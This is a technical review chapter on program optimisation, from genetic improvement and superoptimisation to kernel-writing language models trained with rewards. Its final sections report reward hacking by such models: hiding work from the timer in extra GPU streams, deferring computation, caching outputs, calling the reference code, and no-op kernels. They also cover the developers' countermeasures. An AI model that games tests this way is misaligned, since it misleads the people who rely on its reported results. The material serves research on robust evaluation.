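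Deleting code removes waste if nobody relied on that code for any input. It causes an acceptable loss if the results get worse but stay within a limit the user has set. It does damage if it takes away something a user needs. Deleting the month check gives the same test results whether it does damage, because people sometimes type 13, or removes waste, because another part of the program has already checked the date.

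### Trading speed against correctness

White, Arcuri and Clark (2011), in *Evolutionary Improvement of Programs*, applied genetic improvement to eight C functions of 7 to 94 lines. They wanted versions that executed fewer processor instructions. For a program with total error E on the tests and instruction count C, the main version of their score was

score = 128 × E/(E + 1) + C/(C + 1),

where lower is better. Errors are whole numbers, so a program with any error scores at least 64, while one with no errors scores less than 1. No saving in instructions can make up for a failed test.

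The score is less strict among programs that are badly wrong. A program with a total error of 1,010 and 100 instructions scores slightly better than one with an error of 1,000 and 20,000 instructions. That would be dangerous in a search from scratch, but here most settings put exact or lightly altered copies of the original in the first population.

White and colleagues also tried treating error and instruction count as separate objectives, using SPEA2. SPEA2 appeared in six of the ten best settings for the largest function but hardly ever in those for the other seven functions. They suggest that small functions didn't need the extra exploration.

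The tests evolved alongside the programs. Before each search, the researchers prepared a pool of 2,000 test inputs that together exercised every branch of the original function. The search used 200 of them at a time, plus an archive of up to 50 that had scored well earlier. A test scored highly if it exposed large errors across the population of programs. In each generation, the search kept the better half of the tests and replaced the rest with random ones from the pool. A program that exploited a gap in one set of tests could fail in the next generation.

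This method was most useful for functions with awkward boundary cases. The ten best settings for both triangle functions all used it, but only three or four did for five of the other functions. The alternative also changed the tests, by drawing new random ones in every generation.

The table gives the best result for each function among programs that passed 1,000 final tests, along with a change the researchers found in the evolved versions. The original code had already gone through a standard optimising compiler.

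| Function | Instructions before | Instructions after | Saving | Example of a change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Switch 10 | 143,000 | 2,000 | 98.6% | Replaced ten additions of 1 with one addition of 10 |
| Factorial | 395,189 | 49,664 | 87.4% | Skipped the calculation for large inputs |
| Remainder | 27,025 | 12,318 | 54.4% | Used the built-in remainder operator |
| Triangle 2 | 8,380 | 4,000 | 52.3% | Exploited a pattern in the tests |
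| Triangle 1 | 22,402 | 10,996 | 50.9% | Dropped a step that sorts the sides |
| Sort 2 | 815,882 | 492,217 | 39.7% | Made later passes shorter |
| Sort 1 | 884,842 | 545,878 | 38.3% | Made later passes shorter |
| Select | 97,077 | 70,085 | 27.8% | Removed a repeated check |

Typical savings were smaller. For Sort 2, the median version saved about 3%. Across all the settings tried, including many poor ones, about a third of the runs produced a program that passed the final tests. Most improvements came from removing redundant code. White and colleagues did not expect a search like theirs to turn one sorting algorithm into another.

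### Programs that were fast because they did less

The saving on Triangle 2 was an artefact of the tests. The script that generated them introduced an unintended pattern, which the evolved programs exploited near the start of the function, so improving the code below that point brought no reward. The researchers noticed only after the experiments had finished. The fast versions had passed the 1,000 final tests, which suggests that those tests shared the pattern. Held-out tests are unlikely to reveal this kind of flaw if they come from the same faulty generator.

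The factorial of 34 is divisible by 2³², so a factorial function that uses 32-bit integers wraps around to zero for 34 and every larger input. Some evolved versions of the function skipped the calculation for these inputs and let the test harness supply its default answer of zero. With inputs drawn evenly from −127 to 128, this avoids about nine-tenths of the function's calls to itself. These versions give the same answers as the original under test, but the original's zeros were wrong. They also depend on the harness, much as Tierra's parasites depended on their neighbours' code.

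Triangle 1 takes three side lengths, sorts them in three compare-and-swap steps, and reports whether the triangle is equilateral, isosceles, scalene or impossible. The evolved versions usually dropped the first swap step. White and colleagues write that this doesn't change the function's behaviour, because the check for an impossible triangle only needs the longest side to come last.

However, the printed function looks for equal sides by comparing only the first with the second and the second with the third. Given sides of 5, 3 and 5, the original sorts them into 3, 5 and 5 and finds the matching pair. Without the sort, the order stays 5, 3, 5, and the function classifies the triangle as scalene. Unless other edits compensated, both the tests and the researchers' inspection missed this error.

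The resource measurement was also faulty at first. Simulating every program was slow, so most runs estimated the instruction count from how often a program used each kind of operation. The first version of the estimate gave some operations negative instruction counts, so adding them lowered a program's penalty, and trial runs soon produced heavily bloated programs. The researchers fixed this by requiring every operation's count to be zero or more.

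### Saving energy in larger programs

In *Post-compiler Software Optimization for Reducing Energy*, Schulte, Dorn and colleagues (2014) worked on eight much larger programs from PARSEC, a standard benchmark collection. They edited assembly code, the low-level instructions a compiler produces. Each mutation copied, deleted or swapped whole lines, and crossover combined two versions. They penalized any version that failed a test so heavily that it soon left the population.

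For versions that passed, the search estimated energy use from the running time and the processor's counts of instructions, arithmetic operations and memory accesses. After the search, the researchers took the best version and undid every edit that did not measurably change its estimated energy use. This reversed many deletions in code that the training tests never ran. They then measured the actual energy saving at the wall socket.

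The average saving was 20% over two machines, a large AMD server and a small Intel desktop. It came mostly from two financial programs, blackscholes and swaptions. The median saving across the 16 combinations of program and machine was about 6%, and six had no measurable saving. The table also shows how each optimised program did on about 100 held-out tests with randomly generated options or data.

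| Program | Energy saved, AMD | Held-out tests passed, AMD | Energy saved, Intel | Held-out tests passed, Intel |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| blackscholes | 92.1% | 100% | 85.5% | 100% |
| bodytrack | 0% | 92% | 0% | 100% |
| ferret | 1.6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| fluidanimate | 10.2% | 6% | 0% | 31% |
| freqmine | 3.2% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| swaptions | 42.5% | 100% | 34.4% | 100% |
| vips | 21.7% | 100% | 20.3% | 100% |
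| x264 | 8.3% | 27% | 0% | 100% |

Twelve of the 16 optimised programs passed every held-out test. One of the twelve, vips on Intel, still gave different answers on larger workloads that the researchers ran separately. The AMD version of x264, a video encoder, worked on every held-out video but failed with some option settings.

Two of the four programs that failed held-out tests, bodytrack on AMD and fluidanimate on Intel, had lost functions without saving any measurable energy. For bodytrack, the estimate had still shown an improvement, so the final step kept 19,656 edits that did not change the energy use measured at the wall socket. The estimates were off by 7% on average, and such an error can look like a saving during the search.

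The largest saving came from removing repeated work in Blackscholes, which calculates the prices of financial options. The calculation is so quick that the developers had added a loop to repeat it and make the benchmark last longer. On the Intel machine, deleting one subtraction instruction stopped the repetition. This doesn't affect users who only want the prices, but it defeats the purpose of running the program to keep a processor busy.

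In vips, an image processor, the search deleted a call that filled a region of memory with zeros. Schulte and colleagues judged this step unnecessary, which is right as long as the program overwrites the whole region before reading it. Some savings came without removing any work. In swaptions, many small edits shifted the position of the code in memory, which probably helped the processor predict which instructions would come next.

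### Skipping work on purpose

In 2011, Sidiroglou, Misailovic and colleagues made programs faster by deliberately skipping some passes through a loop (*Managing Performance vs. Accuracy Trade-offs With Loop Perforation*). The user first states how much accuracy the program may lose. The technique suits video encoding, simulation and image search, where the output is already approximate. The researchers don't recommend it for compilers, databases or operating systems.

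Suppose a loop averages the numbers 10, 12, 11, 13, 9, 12, 10 and 11, which have an average of 11. Using only every second number, starting with the first, gives 10, which is 9% too low and within a 10% error limit. If the loop added up the numbers instead, skipping the same ones would give 40 rather than 88, an error of 55%.

To find loops where such cuts are acceptable, the system shortens one loop at a time and runs the program on sample inputs. It rejects a cut that crashes the program, exceeds the accuracy limit, saves no time or causes a memory error. It checks for memory errors because they can leave the output unchanged in one run and crash the program in another. In swaptions, the system tried skipping half the passes in each of 25 loops. It accepted one cut and rejected the rest because six crashed the program, twelve lost too much accuracy, four saved no time and two caused memory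 errors.

The system then combined the cuts that had passed. With a 10% limit on lost accuracy, bodytrack, which follows a person's movements on video, ran 6.9 times as fast on the sample inputs. On new inputs it ran 4.8 times as fast, with an error of 6.6%. Blackscholes ran about 29 times as fast on new inputs with no error, probably because the system had cut the same repeated loop that the energy search had removed. Ferret, an image search program, ran only 7% faster.

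The limit applied only to the sample inputs, and errors on other inputs could exceed it. With a limit of 2.5%, x264 had an average error of 5.15% on new videos. The average can also be low when one output is badly wrong. If a program produces ten equally weighted numbers, nine of them exact and one wrong by 100%, the average error is 10%. Sidiroglou and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing a separate measure for each program. In bodytrack, for example, errors in the position of the torso counted for more than errors in the forearms.

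Three of the researchers from the energy study later explored similar trade-offs using genetic search. In *Automatically Exploring Tradeoffs Between Software Output Fidelity and Energy Costs*, Dorn, Lacomis and colleagues looked for versions of a program that use less energy but produce somewhat less faithful output.

### Removing unused features

Debloating removes code that a particular user doesn't need. This can make a program faster and leave attackers with less code to exploit. The unneeded code usually comes from programmers adding features and reusing large libraries, whereas bloat in genetic programming comes from the search.

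*A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (2023) distinguishes code that no intended user needs, such as library functions the program never calls, from code that only some users need. A tool can safely remove the second kind only if it has correct information about the user.

*Effective Program Debloating via Reinforcement Learning* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduces Chisel, a system that shrinks programs by removing pieces of code. A test script compiles and runs each candidate program and checks whether it still does what the user wants. If a smaller version passes, Chisel keeps it. Many removals are bound to fail, for instance because they delete a variable that the remaining code uses. Chisel learns from earlier attempts which candidates are likely to pass, and tries those first.

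Heo and colleagues tested Chisel on ten UNIX utilities of 13,000 to 90,000 lines of code each. Chisel finished all ten, while one earlier tool failed to finish six of them within 12 hours and another failed to finish two. The researchers report that Chisel removed all the unwanted features and reduced the amount of code open to attack.

When Chisel stops, removing any single remaining statement would make the script fail. The program may still not be the smallest possible. If one statement adds 1 to a number and the next subtracts 1, removing either alone gives a wrong answer, so both may stay. But Chisel does remove any safety check that the script never exercises. If every date in the script is valid, it removes the month check, because the program passes without it.

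Chisel's project page describes the reduced program as correct with respect to its specification and "therefore robust". That follows only if the script covers everything the program has to withstand, so under Chisel's instructions, users should include any unusual cases they know of and run as much as possible of the code they want to keep.

A later study, *Improving Program Debloating with 1-DU Chain Minimality*, found that Chisel removed the most code and was effective at removing known vulnerabilities, but could also bring back vulnerabilities that developers had already fixed. A security fix is often just an added check that ordinary tests rarely trigger. Another tool, Razor, keeps extra code related to the code that the tests run. It avoided bringing back old vulnerabilities but reduced program size by only 54%. The study lists four program crashes as a weakness of each tool. Its own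 method tries to keep statements that supply data to the remaining code.

Xin, Kim and colleagues argue in *Program Debloating via Stochastic Optimization* that most debloating tools focus on size and neglect other aspects of the problem. Minimising size is particularly risky for error-handling code, which takes up space but rarely runs. A tool that minimises size treats every deleted line as a gain, whereas Schulte and colleagues' final step restored such code when removing it saved no energy.

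### Telling waste from damage

To classify a deletion, a designer first has to know which inputs now give different results. The designer can look for these inputs by running the original and modified programs on new inputs and comparing the results. Schulte and colleagues suggest using existing random-testing tools for this. The tests have to vary the options and input size as well as the data, because x264 failed when the options changed and fluidanimate failed when the input size changed.

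A program that passes its tests may still fail on rare inputs. Random inputs, for instance, would be unlikely to include two equal sides, so they could easily miss the fault in Triangle 1. A designer who knows what was deleted can test for its absence directly, for example by trying equal sides in every position.

After finding a difference, the designer needs to know who depends on the old result and how much error they can accept. Records of past use can show whether anyone uses a feature, but they are a poor way to judge whether a safety check is needed, because an attacker can deliberately send the rare input that the deleted check would have stopped.

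Comparing a modified program with the original can't show whether the original's behaviour was intended. White and colleagues had not specified which inputs the factorial function should accept, so their system treated the overflowed zeros as correct answers. Skipping large inputs removes waste if the function is only meant for small numbers, but if users need the factorial of 40, both versions are wrong.

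## Requiring correctness before cost is counted

White and colleagues scaled their score so that no saving in instructions could make up for a failed test. A designer can get the same protection without scaling by checking correctness first and then ranking only the correct programs by cost. Correctness and cost are never added together, so there is no weight on nodes or milliseconds that could be set high enough for a do-nothing program to outscore a correct one.

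### Comparing programs two at a time

Deb (1998), in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, set out this kind of rule for engineering designs that have to satisfy constraints. The journal version followed in 2000. In terms of programs, his rules for comparing two candidates are:

- A correct program beats an incorrect one.
- Of two correct programs, the cheaper one wins.
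- Of two incorrect programs, the less wrong one wins.

In the earlier sorting example, the 40-node program beats the other two. The 12-node program beats the 1-node program, regardless of size, because it fails seven tests instead of nine. With a penalty of 0.2 per node, the 1-node program had ranked above the 12-node one.

A tie-break on size also puts quality first, but it applies to incorrect programs too. If two programs fail the same number of tests, the tie-break prefers the smaller one, while Deb's rules leave them tied. A search using Deb's rules can therefore keep new code that doesn't yet help a program pass more tests. But the rules don't restrain growth until the first correct program appears, so the search may still need a size limit.

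The rules also save work. Deb points out that a designer wouldn't bother to calculate the cost of a design that breaks a constraint. Similarly, a search needn't time a program that gives wrong answers.

Deb first ran a search with an ordinary penalty, the method the rules replace, on the design of a welded beam with five constraints. The penalty applied to broken constraints, so a low weight had the same effect as a heavy penalty on resources. Thirteen of the 50 runs with a weight of 1 never found a permitted design, and only three came within 10% of the best known one. With larger weights, all 50 runs found permitted designs, but the best result was usually more than 50% from the optimum. The first permitted design had such an advantage that its copies took over the population.

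Deb's rules give the first permitted design a similar advantage, because it beats every design that breaks a constraint. Deb therefore combined the rules with a method that keeps the permitted designs varied. On all nine test problems, the combination repeatedly found solutions closer to the optimum than those published earlier.

### Searching for faster machine code

Superoptimisation is the search for the fastest program that does the same job as a given one. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, did this for short pieces of machine code with a system called STOKE. It minimises

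cost = eq + perf,

where eq measures how far a candidate's results differ from the original's, and perf is lower for faster code. To calculate eq, STOKE runs the candidate on 32 test inputs, counts the output bits that differ from the original's, and adds a penalty for errors such as illegal memory accesses. It estimates speed from the average delay of each instruction, because timing every candidate would take too long.

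This formula adds a term for quality to one for resource use, as a subtracted penalty does, and *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) gives each term an explicit weight. STOKE avoids favoring fast but incorrect programs by leaving speed out of the first phase of the search and requiring a proof of correctness.

The first phase, called synthesis, starts from random instructions and tries to bring eq down to zero. An early version of STOKE lacked this phase and started from the slow original instead. It could produce code about as good as a standard compiler's, but it rarely matched expert code. To reach a different algorithm, the search would have had to build the new code next to the old, with the speed penalty rising, and delete the old code only at the end. This is another case of the stepping-stone problem. Because synthesis ignores speed, it doesn't penalize the intermediate programs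 for being slow.

The optimisation phase starts from programs known to be correct, including the original, and uses both terms. STOKE always accepts a change that lowers the cost, and accepts one that raises it by Δ with probability e^(−0.1Δ). Suppose a change makes one output bit wrong in each of the 32 tests but reduces the estimated delay by 12 units. The cost rises by 20, so STOKE accepts the change about 14% of the time. An incorrect shortcut can therefore last for a while, and later changes may repair it.

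When a candidate passes all the tests, STOKE uses a theorem prover to check whether any starting state of the processor and memory would make the candidate's results differ from the original's. If the prover finds one, STOKE adds it to the tests. STOKE runs the tests first because it could run nearly 500,000 of them a second, but fewer than 100 proofs. To keep the proofs manageable, Schkufza and colleagues simplified how the prover handles some memory addresses and 64-bit multiplication and division. At the end, STOKE measures the actual running times of the candidates whose cost is within 20% of the lowest and returns the fastest.

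STOKE's code for a multiplication routine from the OpenSSL encryption library was 16 lines shorter than the output of the gcc compiler at its highest optimisation setting and ran 1.6 times as fast. It was also slightly faster than an expert's handwritten code. STOKE had replaced four multiplications with a single wider one. On most other benchmarks, it matched or beat the standard compilers.

However, STOKE can't handle loops. Given a loop that doubles every number in a list, it could only rewrite the instructions inside the loop, and the result was slower than the code gcc produced.

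### Finding the cheapest program that meets a specification

Program synthesis builds a program from a specification, which states what the output must be for every input. Many programs may satisfy the same specification. *Optimizing Synthesis with Metasketches* (Bornholt, Torlak and colleagues, 2016) defines optimal synthesis as finding the program with the lowest cost among those in a given set of candidates that satisfy the specification.

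One of their examples is a program that returns the larger of two numbers, a and b. If every operation costs 1, the program "if a > b, return a, otherwise return b" costs 2, for one comparison and one branch. If branches cost 8, the same program costs 9, and a cheaper solution is

a + (b − a) × (a ≤ b),

where the comparison counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. This costs 4. A program that simply returns a costs nothing under either set of prices, but it never wins, because it is wrong whenever b is larger. Prices affect only the choice among correct programs.

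Bornholt and colleagues' system, Synapse, divides candidate programs among many templates with gaps to fill. For each template, a solver finds a program that works on all the inputs tried so far, then looks for an input on which it fails. If there is one, the solver adds it to those inputs and finds another program. If there is none, the program is correct, and from then on Synapse looks only for correct programs with a lower penalty.

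Requiring correctness without considering resource use can produce very large programs. A solver that looked only for a correct program to search a sorted list of 15 numbers produced one of 7.1 megabytes, while Synapse produced one of 349 bytes.

Hu and D'Antoni (2018), in *Syntax-Guided Synthesis with Quantitative Syntactic Objectives*, use an existing solver to find any correct program, then run it repeatedly to find one with a strictly lower penalty, until none exists. In their example, the first program for returning the larger of two numbers might contain two if-statements. The next search allows at most one, and a later search removes some pointless additions of zero. Their tool found optimal programs for 15 of 26 benchmarks, in about the time needed to find any correct program.

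Proving that a program has the lowest possible cost can take much longer than finding it. On one image-processing problem, Synapse found the best program after 112 seconds and then spent another 1,628 seconds proving that it was optimal. A user who stops the search during the proof still has a correct program and loses only the guarantee that its cost is the lowest.

### Tests in place of proofs

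Few systems can prove that large programs are equivalent, so many use tests to decide which programs may compete on speed. Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *SuperCoder*, trained a language model to speed up assembly code that gcc had already optimised. The programs averaged 130 lines and could contain loops, which existing equivalence checkers for assembly couldn't handle. The reward was

- 0 if the program failed to compile or failed any test
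- its speed-up over gcc's version if it passed them all.

This reward gives nothing to a program that just returns an empty list and passes one test, however fast it is, whereas a score that multiplies tests passed by speed-up would give it credit.

Training raised the share of programs that passed all their tests from 61.4% to 95.0%, and the average speed-up from 1.10 to 1.46. In these averages, a failed or slower program counts as a speed-up of 1. A different reward, which gave partial credit for passing some tests, produced an average speed-up of 1.38. The difference is too small to conclude much, because 1.38 lies within the main result's 95% confidence interval of 1.34 to 1.58.

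Wei and colleagues withheld the tests from the model, a precaution that also matters for graphics-processor kernels. On average, the tests ran 96.2% of the lines in the evaluation programs and took 87.3% of the possible branches, but a program could pass them and still have lost some of its functionality. The researchers examined code by Claude Opus 4, a model they had not trained, and found that one of the nine kinds of change it made was to remove stack canaries. A compiler places these values in memory so that a program can detect when something has overwritten its data, often a sign of an attack. Tests that never overwrite memory in this way can't detect that the check is gone.

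For some programs, random tests can come close to a proof. *Mirage* (2024) speeds up calculations on large arrays of numbers and compares each new version with the original on random inputs, using arithmetic in a finite field, a number system with a fixed number of values. Polynomials are a simple example of why this works. Two different polynomials of degree 10 can agree on at most 10 values of x, so a test that picks x at random from a million values has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing the difference. The chance that two independent tests both miss it is at most 1 in 10 billion. Mirage extends this reasoning to a restricted class of array calculations, but random tests give hardly any guarantee for programs in general.

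Developers of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, can often prove that an optimisation is correct because they work on short code patterns. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026) explains that they accept an optimisation only if it is both correct and worthwhile. They check correctness with a prover called Alive2 because manual testing misses subtle errors. To judge whether the optimisation is worthwhile, they can use another tool to estimate how many processor cycles the new code needs.

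Systems that optimize programs need to check both correctness and speed, since correct code can be slow. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026) combines formal verification with a language model that rewrites programs to delay calculations until the results are needed. On average, the rewritten programs took nearly twice as long to run as those from Wyvern, an existing tool for the same job, although about 10% ran faster.

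### Before any program is correct

The SuperCoder model started with working assembly code from gcc and could earn a reward of about 1 by returning it unchanged. When Wei and colleagues gave the trained model only the original C program, it produced no assembly code that compiled. If training had begun under those conditions, every attempt might have earned zero, which would have left no basis for preferring one over another.

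Deb's third rule avoids this by ranking incorrect programs, but it needs a good measure of how wrong they are. At first, STOKE gave no credit for a correct value in the wrong register, one of the processor's small storage slots. Schkufza and colleagues then changed the measure to give this mistake only a small penalty. STOKE found a correct version of the OpenSSL routine with the new measure, while in the same amount of time the old one did only slightly better than random search.

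Even the improved measure failed on three of 25 bit-manipulation problems. One was to round a number up to the next power of two. A power of two contains a single 1 in binary, so a program that always returns zero gets only one bit wrong per answer, or 32 of 1,024 bits across 32 tests with 32-bit answers. The synthesis phase doesn't count speed, so the cause was the measure of correctness, not a resource penalty.

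The proof prevented STOKE from returning the zero program, but it didn't guide the search toward a correct one. STOKE fell back on optimising the original code, with results about as good as a standard compiler's. Schkufza and colleagues expect similar difficulty with any complex calculation that ends in a single yes or no, as the parity task does.

### What the specification leaves out

A proof covers only the behaviour in the specification. Alive2 uses the original program as the specification, but only on inputs for which that program's behaviour is defined. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) explains that, on those inputs, the new code must give the same result and introduce no undefined behaviour. On all other inputs, the new code may do anything. In C, for example, adding 1 to the largest signed integer is undefined, so a compiler may delete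 a safety check that relies on the result becoming negative.

A new program has no original to compare with, so the designer has to write the whole specification. For sorting, it has two parts:

1. Each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it.
2. The output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

The table shows five possible outputs for the input 3, 1, 3.

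| Output | In order | Same numbers, same counts |
|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Yes | No |
| 3, 1, 3 | No | Yes |
| 1, 3 | Yes | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | Yes | No |
| 1, 3, 3 | Yes | Yes |

If a sorting specification requires only that the output be in order, an optimal synthesiser that minimises size can return a program that always outputs the empty list, along with a proof that the program meets the specification and that no smaller one does. A program that returns its input unchanged is enough if the specification requires only that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Weakening the same-numbers requirement also fails, even when the output must be in order. For an input such as 3, 1, 3, requiring only the same length would allow 1, 1, 1, and requiring the same numbers without counting repeats would allow 1, 3.

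Hu and D'Antoni's specification for the larger of two numbers, x and y, has a similar structure. The result must be at least x and at least y, and it must equal one of them. Without the last condition, a program could always return the largest integer the computer can store, and with only that condition, it could always return x.

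## Language models trained to write fast code

SuperCoder's reward gave no credit for speed until a program had passed every test. Training systems for graphics-processor code usually follow the same rule, but language models have still earned high rewards with programs that weren't fast. Some of these programs did their work where the timer didn't measure it. Others passed the tests by calling the code they were meant to replace.

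### From a kernel to a reward

A kernel is a small program that runs one computation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. Programmers write kernels in CUDA, a programming system from the chip maker Nvidia, or in Triton, which resembles Python and hides more of the hardware details. Few good kernels are public, so researchers often train models with rewards rather than by imitation alone.

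Many training studies use KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 tasks. Each task supplies a reference program written with PyTorch, a library that has well-tuned kernels for common operations. The model has to write a replacement that uses its own kernels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, and Level 3 has 50 complete neural networks. In Level 2, the model can use fusion, in which one kernel performs several operations without writing intermediate results to memory.

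A test harness puts each program through three steps:

1. It compiles the program.
2. It runs the program and the reference on the same random inputs and checks that the outputs agree within a small tolerance, because two correct programs may round fractions differently.
3. It times both and calculates the speed-up.

A program that fails either of the first two steps usually earns nothing. Otherwise the reward rises with the speed-up.

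### Work that the timer missed

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model in three stages. The first two taught it to write CUDA code that ran and gave correct results, and only the third rewarded speed. They also tested programs on 1,000 random inputs because they found the usual five too few.

Even so, 82 of the 250 programs from the initial training (32.8%) evaded the timer. They raised the apparent overall speed-up to 18 times, although the computation was no faster.

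A graphics processor takes its work from queues called streams, and work in different streams can run at the same time. KernelBench placed a start marker in the main stream, ran the program, and placed an end marker in the same stream. The programs created extra streams and moved the computation there, so little work remained in the main stream between the markers. The harness waited for the other streams only after the end marker, so the output was complete and correct when the harness checked it.

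If the computation takes 10 milliseconds, as in the reference, but the two markers are 0.1 milliseconds apart, the harness reports a 100-fold speed-up. More output tests wouldn't reveal the problem, because the output is correct. The sleeping programs in GenProg exploited a similar gap in a CPU-time limit.

If the apparent speed-up of 18 times is an arithmetic mean, and the other 168 programs averaged 3.12 times, as the final system did, then the 82 programs that evaded the timer must have averaged about 48 times.

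Users on GitHub, a site for sharing code, found a second exploit, delayed computation. The program was supposed to multiply two matrices, but it returned an object that looked like the answer and only stored the two inputs. The multiplication ran only when the correctness check read the object's contents, after the timer had stopped.

Other programs finished sooner because they had less to compute. They lowered settings that each KernelBench task fixes, such as the batch size, which is the number of examples the program processes together.

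In the fourth exploit, a program saved its output under the memory address of the input. When a new input arrived at the same address, the program returned the saved output without computing anything. This should fail because the new input usually needs a different answer, but Li and colleagues report that the saved output fell within the tolerance in a few cases. This could happen if, for example, the task were to average a million random numbers between 0 and 1. The average is almost always close to 0.5, so a saved one would almost certainly pass a check with a tolerance of 0.01.

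### What CUDA-L1's developers changed

To counter the extra streams, the researchers changed the harness so that the end marker waits for every stream. They write that changing the model's instructions was not enough. To counter delayed computation, they required the output to be an ordinary PyTorch array with its own memory. They also instructed the model not to save earlier results or alter the task's settings.

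The benchmark *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) makes the timing harder to cheat. It installs each kernel in a complete AI system, and a separate client measures the time from sending a request to receiving the response. Any work the kernel runs in an extra stream then either adds to that time or finishes too late, which makes the output wrong.

Li and colleagues added a second model that inspected a program whenever the reward jumped. They kept a database of known hacks and showed this model the three most similar to the program. The database should help most against variations on known hacks, because a new kind of hack has no close match in it.

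They also limited how much a single high reward could affect training by measuring each reward in standard deviations from the mean and cutting off anything beyond 1.5. They chose 1.5 because they considered a 1.5-fold speed-up significant, but the limit is in standard deviations, so it doesn't correspond to any fixed speed-up.

Any speed-up that exceeded 3, or was more than twice the previous record, was measured again on another graphics processor and accepted only if the two results differed by less than 10%. This catches random timing errors, but it wouldn't catch a program that evades the timer, because the program would do the same on both machines.

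After these changes, the mean speed-up over the reference programs was 3.12 and the median was 1.42. Much of the mean therefore came from a few large gains, the largest 120-fold. The mean was 2.77 against the same programs optimised by PyTorch's compiler. The speed reward contributed to the result, since the mean had been only 1.36 after the two stages that ignored speed.

A very large speed-up can be legitimate. One reference program multiplied a diagonal matrix by another matrix in full, although nearly all the numbers in a diagonal matrix are zero. The model's version multiplied each row of the other matrix by a single number and ran 64 times as fast.

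### How training spreads a rare shortcut

Smaller models found simpler ways to pass. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, gave each correct kernel a score of

0.3 + speed-up,

and each incorrect one zero. In early experiments with a model of 7 billion weights, programs often ran the reference code. Some copied it. Others wrapped a faulty kernel in an instruction to use PyTorch if the kernel failed, or defined the new program as an empty extension of the reference. All of these give correct answers at about the reference's speed, so they score about 1.3.

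The training method explains why such programs spread. For each task, the model makes 16 attempts, and the system converts each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes the choices behind an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The table shows the advantage for one attempt that copies the reference, alongside genuine kernels with a speed-up of 1.5 (a score of 1.8) and failures that score zero.

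| Attempts in the group | Advantage of the copy | Of each honest kernel | Of each failure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 copy, 15 failures | 3.87 | – | −0.26 |
| 1 copy, 8 honest kernels, 7 failures | 0.36 | 0.94 | −1.12 |
| 1 copy, 12 honest kernels, 3 failures | −0.19 | 0.53 | −2.05 |

When every honest attempt fails, the copy's advantage is ten times what it is in the second group. It would be 3.87 whether the copy scored 1.3 or 100, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. Capping the speed-up therefore gives no protection in such a group. CUDA-L1's limit of 1.5 standard deviations would give protection, because it applies after the division.

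The model learns nothing from a group in which all 16 attempts fail, so on tasks that are too hard for it, only the groups that contain a shortcut change its behaviour. If the model copies the reference in 1% of its attempts, about 15% of groups will contain at least one copy, and each of those groups makes copying more likely.

Baronio and colleagues conclude that reward hacking usually appears when a task is too hard for the model. They switched to QwQ-32B, a stronger model with 32 billion weights, so that honest attempts would earn a reward more often. This change corresponds to moving down the rows of the table.

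Hacks still appeared, but they were less complete. On Level 2 tasks, the stronger model wrote kernels for easy steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and left the expensive step to PyTorch. The researchers responded with format checks that gave zero to any program containing PyTorch's functional operators or the instructions that programs had used to fall back on the reference or extend it. These checks are based only on a program's text, so they can also reject harmless uses of the same words.

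They also found a fault in the harness. It ran the reference just before the new kernel, which then received the same memory for its output, with the correct answer still in it. A kernel could compute only part of the output and still pass. Running the new kernel first prevented this.

### Partial credit and a penalty on length

Baronio and colleagues gave partial credit to programs that compiled or ran, as a possible remedy for groups in which every attempt fails. The model then began to produce kernels that compiled but were incorrect.

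*AMDKernelVault* (2026), a training study for AMD chips, gives a more favourable account of partial credit. Its reward included partial credit for compiling, which gave the model something to learn from early in training, and a limited term for speed, so that random variation in timing couldn't outweigh correctness. The trained model solved 13 of 31 test tasks (41.94%) within five attempts, compared with 12 (38.71%) for Claude Sonnet 4. The two studies used different rewards and models, so whether partial credit is harmful may depend on the setting.

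Baronio and colleagues also penalized a 14-billion-parameter model for the length of its responses, including the reasoning it wrote before the code. After ten training steps, the model had stopped writing any reasoning and its reward had collapsed. Something similar happened to the populations that shrank to single nodes under a size penalty.

The researchers trained the final model, Kevin, on 180 tasks and evaluated it on 100. It made 16 separate series of eight attempts at each evaluation task. It produced at least one correct kernel for 82% of the tasks, compared with 56% for QwQ-32B. The mean speed-up of the best kernel for each task rose from 0.53 to 1.10, with unsolved tasks counted as zero. The average speed-up for a single series was 0.40, up from 0.08.

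### Kernels that compute nothing useful

In 2026, researchers at Makora, which develops software for writing kernels, trained a stronger model. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, gave incorrect kernels zero and correct ones

1 / (1 + e^(0.8 − s)),

where s is the speed-up over code from TorchInductor, PyTorch's compiler. A kernel as fast as the compiler's earns 0.55, and one twice as fast earns 0.77. The reward can't exceed 1, so a false speed-up of 100 earns hardly more than one of 10. But even an extremely slow program earns about 0.31 if its output is correct, which leaves a reason to let PyTorch do the work.

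The researchers describe six kinds of hack. They first tested for these hacks with reachability analysis, which checks whether the main program refers to a kernel. The last column shows which hacks this check should detect, based on how it works.

| Hack | What the program does | Detectable by reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls the PyTorch operator instead of a custom kernel | Yes, if it refers to no kernel |
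| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel but never calls it | Yes |
| Ghost optimisation | Calls its kernel only in a branch that never runs | No |
| Unused output | Runs a kernel and ignores the result | No |
| Identity kernel | Calls the PyTorch operator, then uses a kernel to copy the answer | No |
| No-op kernel | Uses kernels to add zeros or multiply by ones | No |

The analysis starts at the main part of the program and lists every name used there. It then looks up the definition of each name, adds the names in that definition, and continues until it finds no new names. If the list contains no kernel, the reward is zero. The list still includes kernels that only add zeros and kernels in branches that never run.

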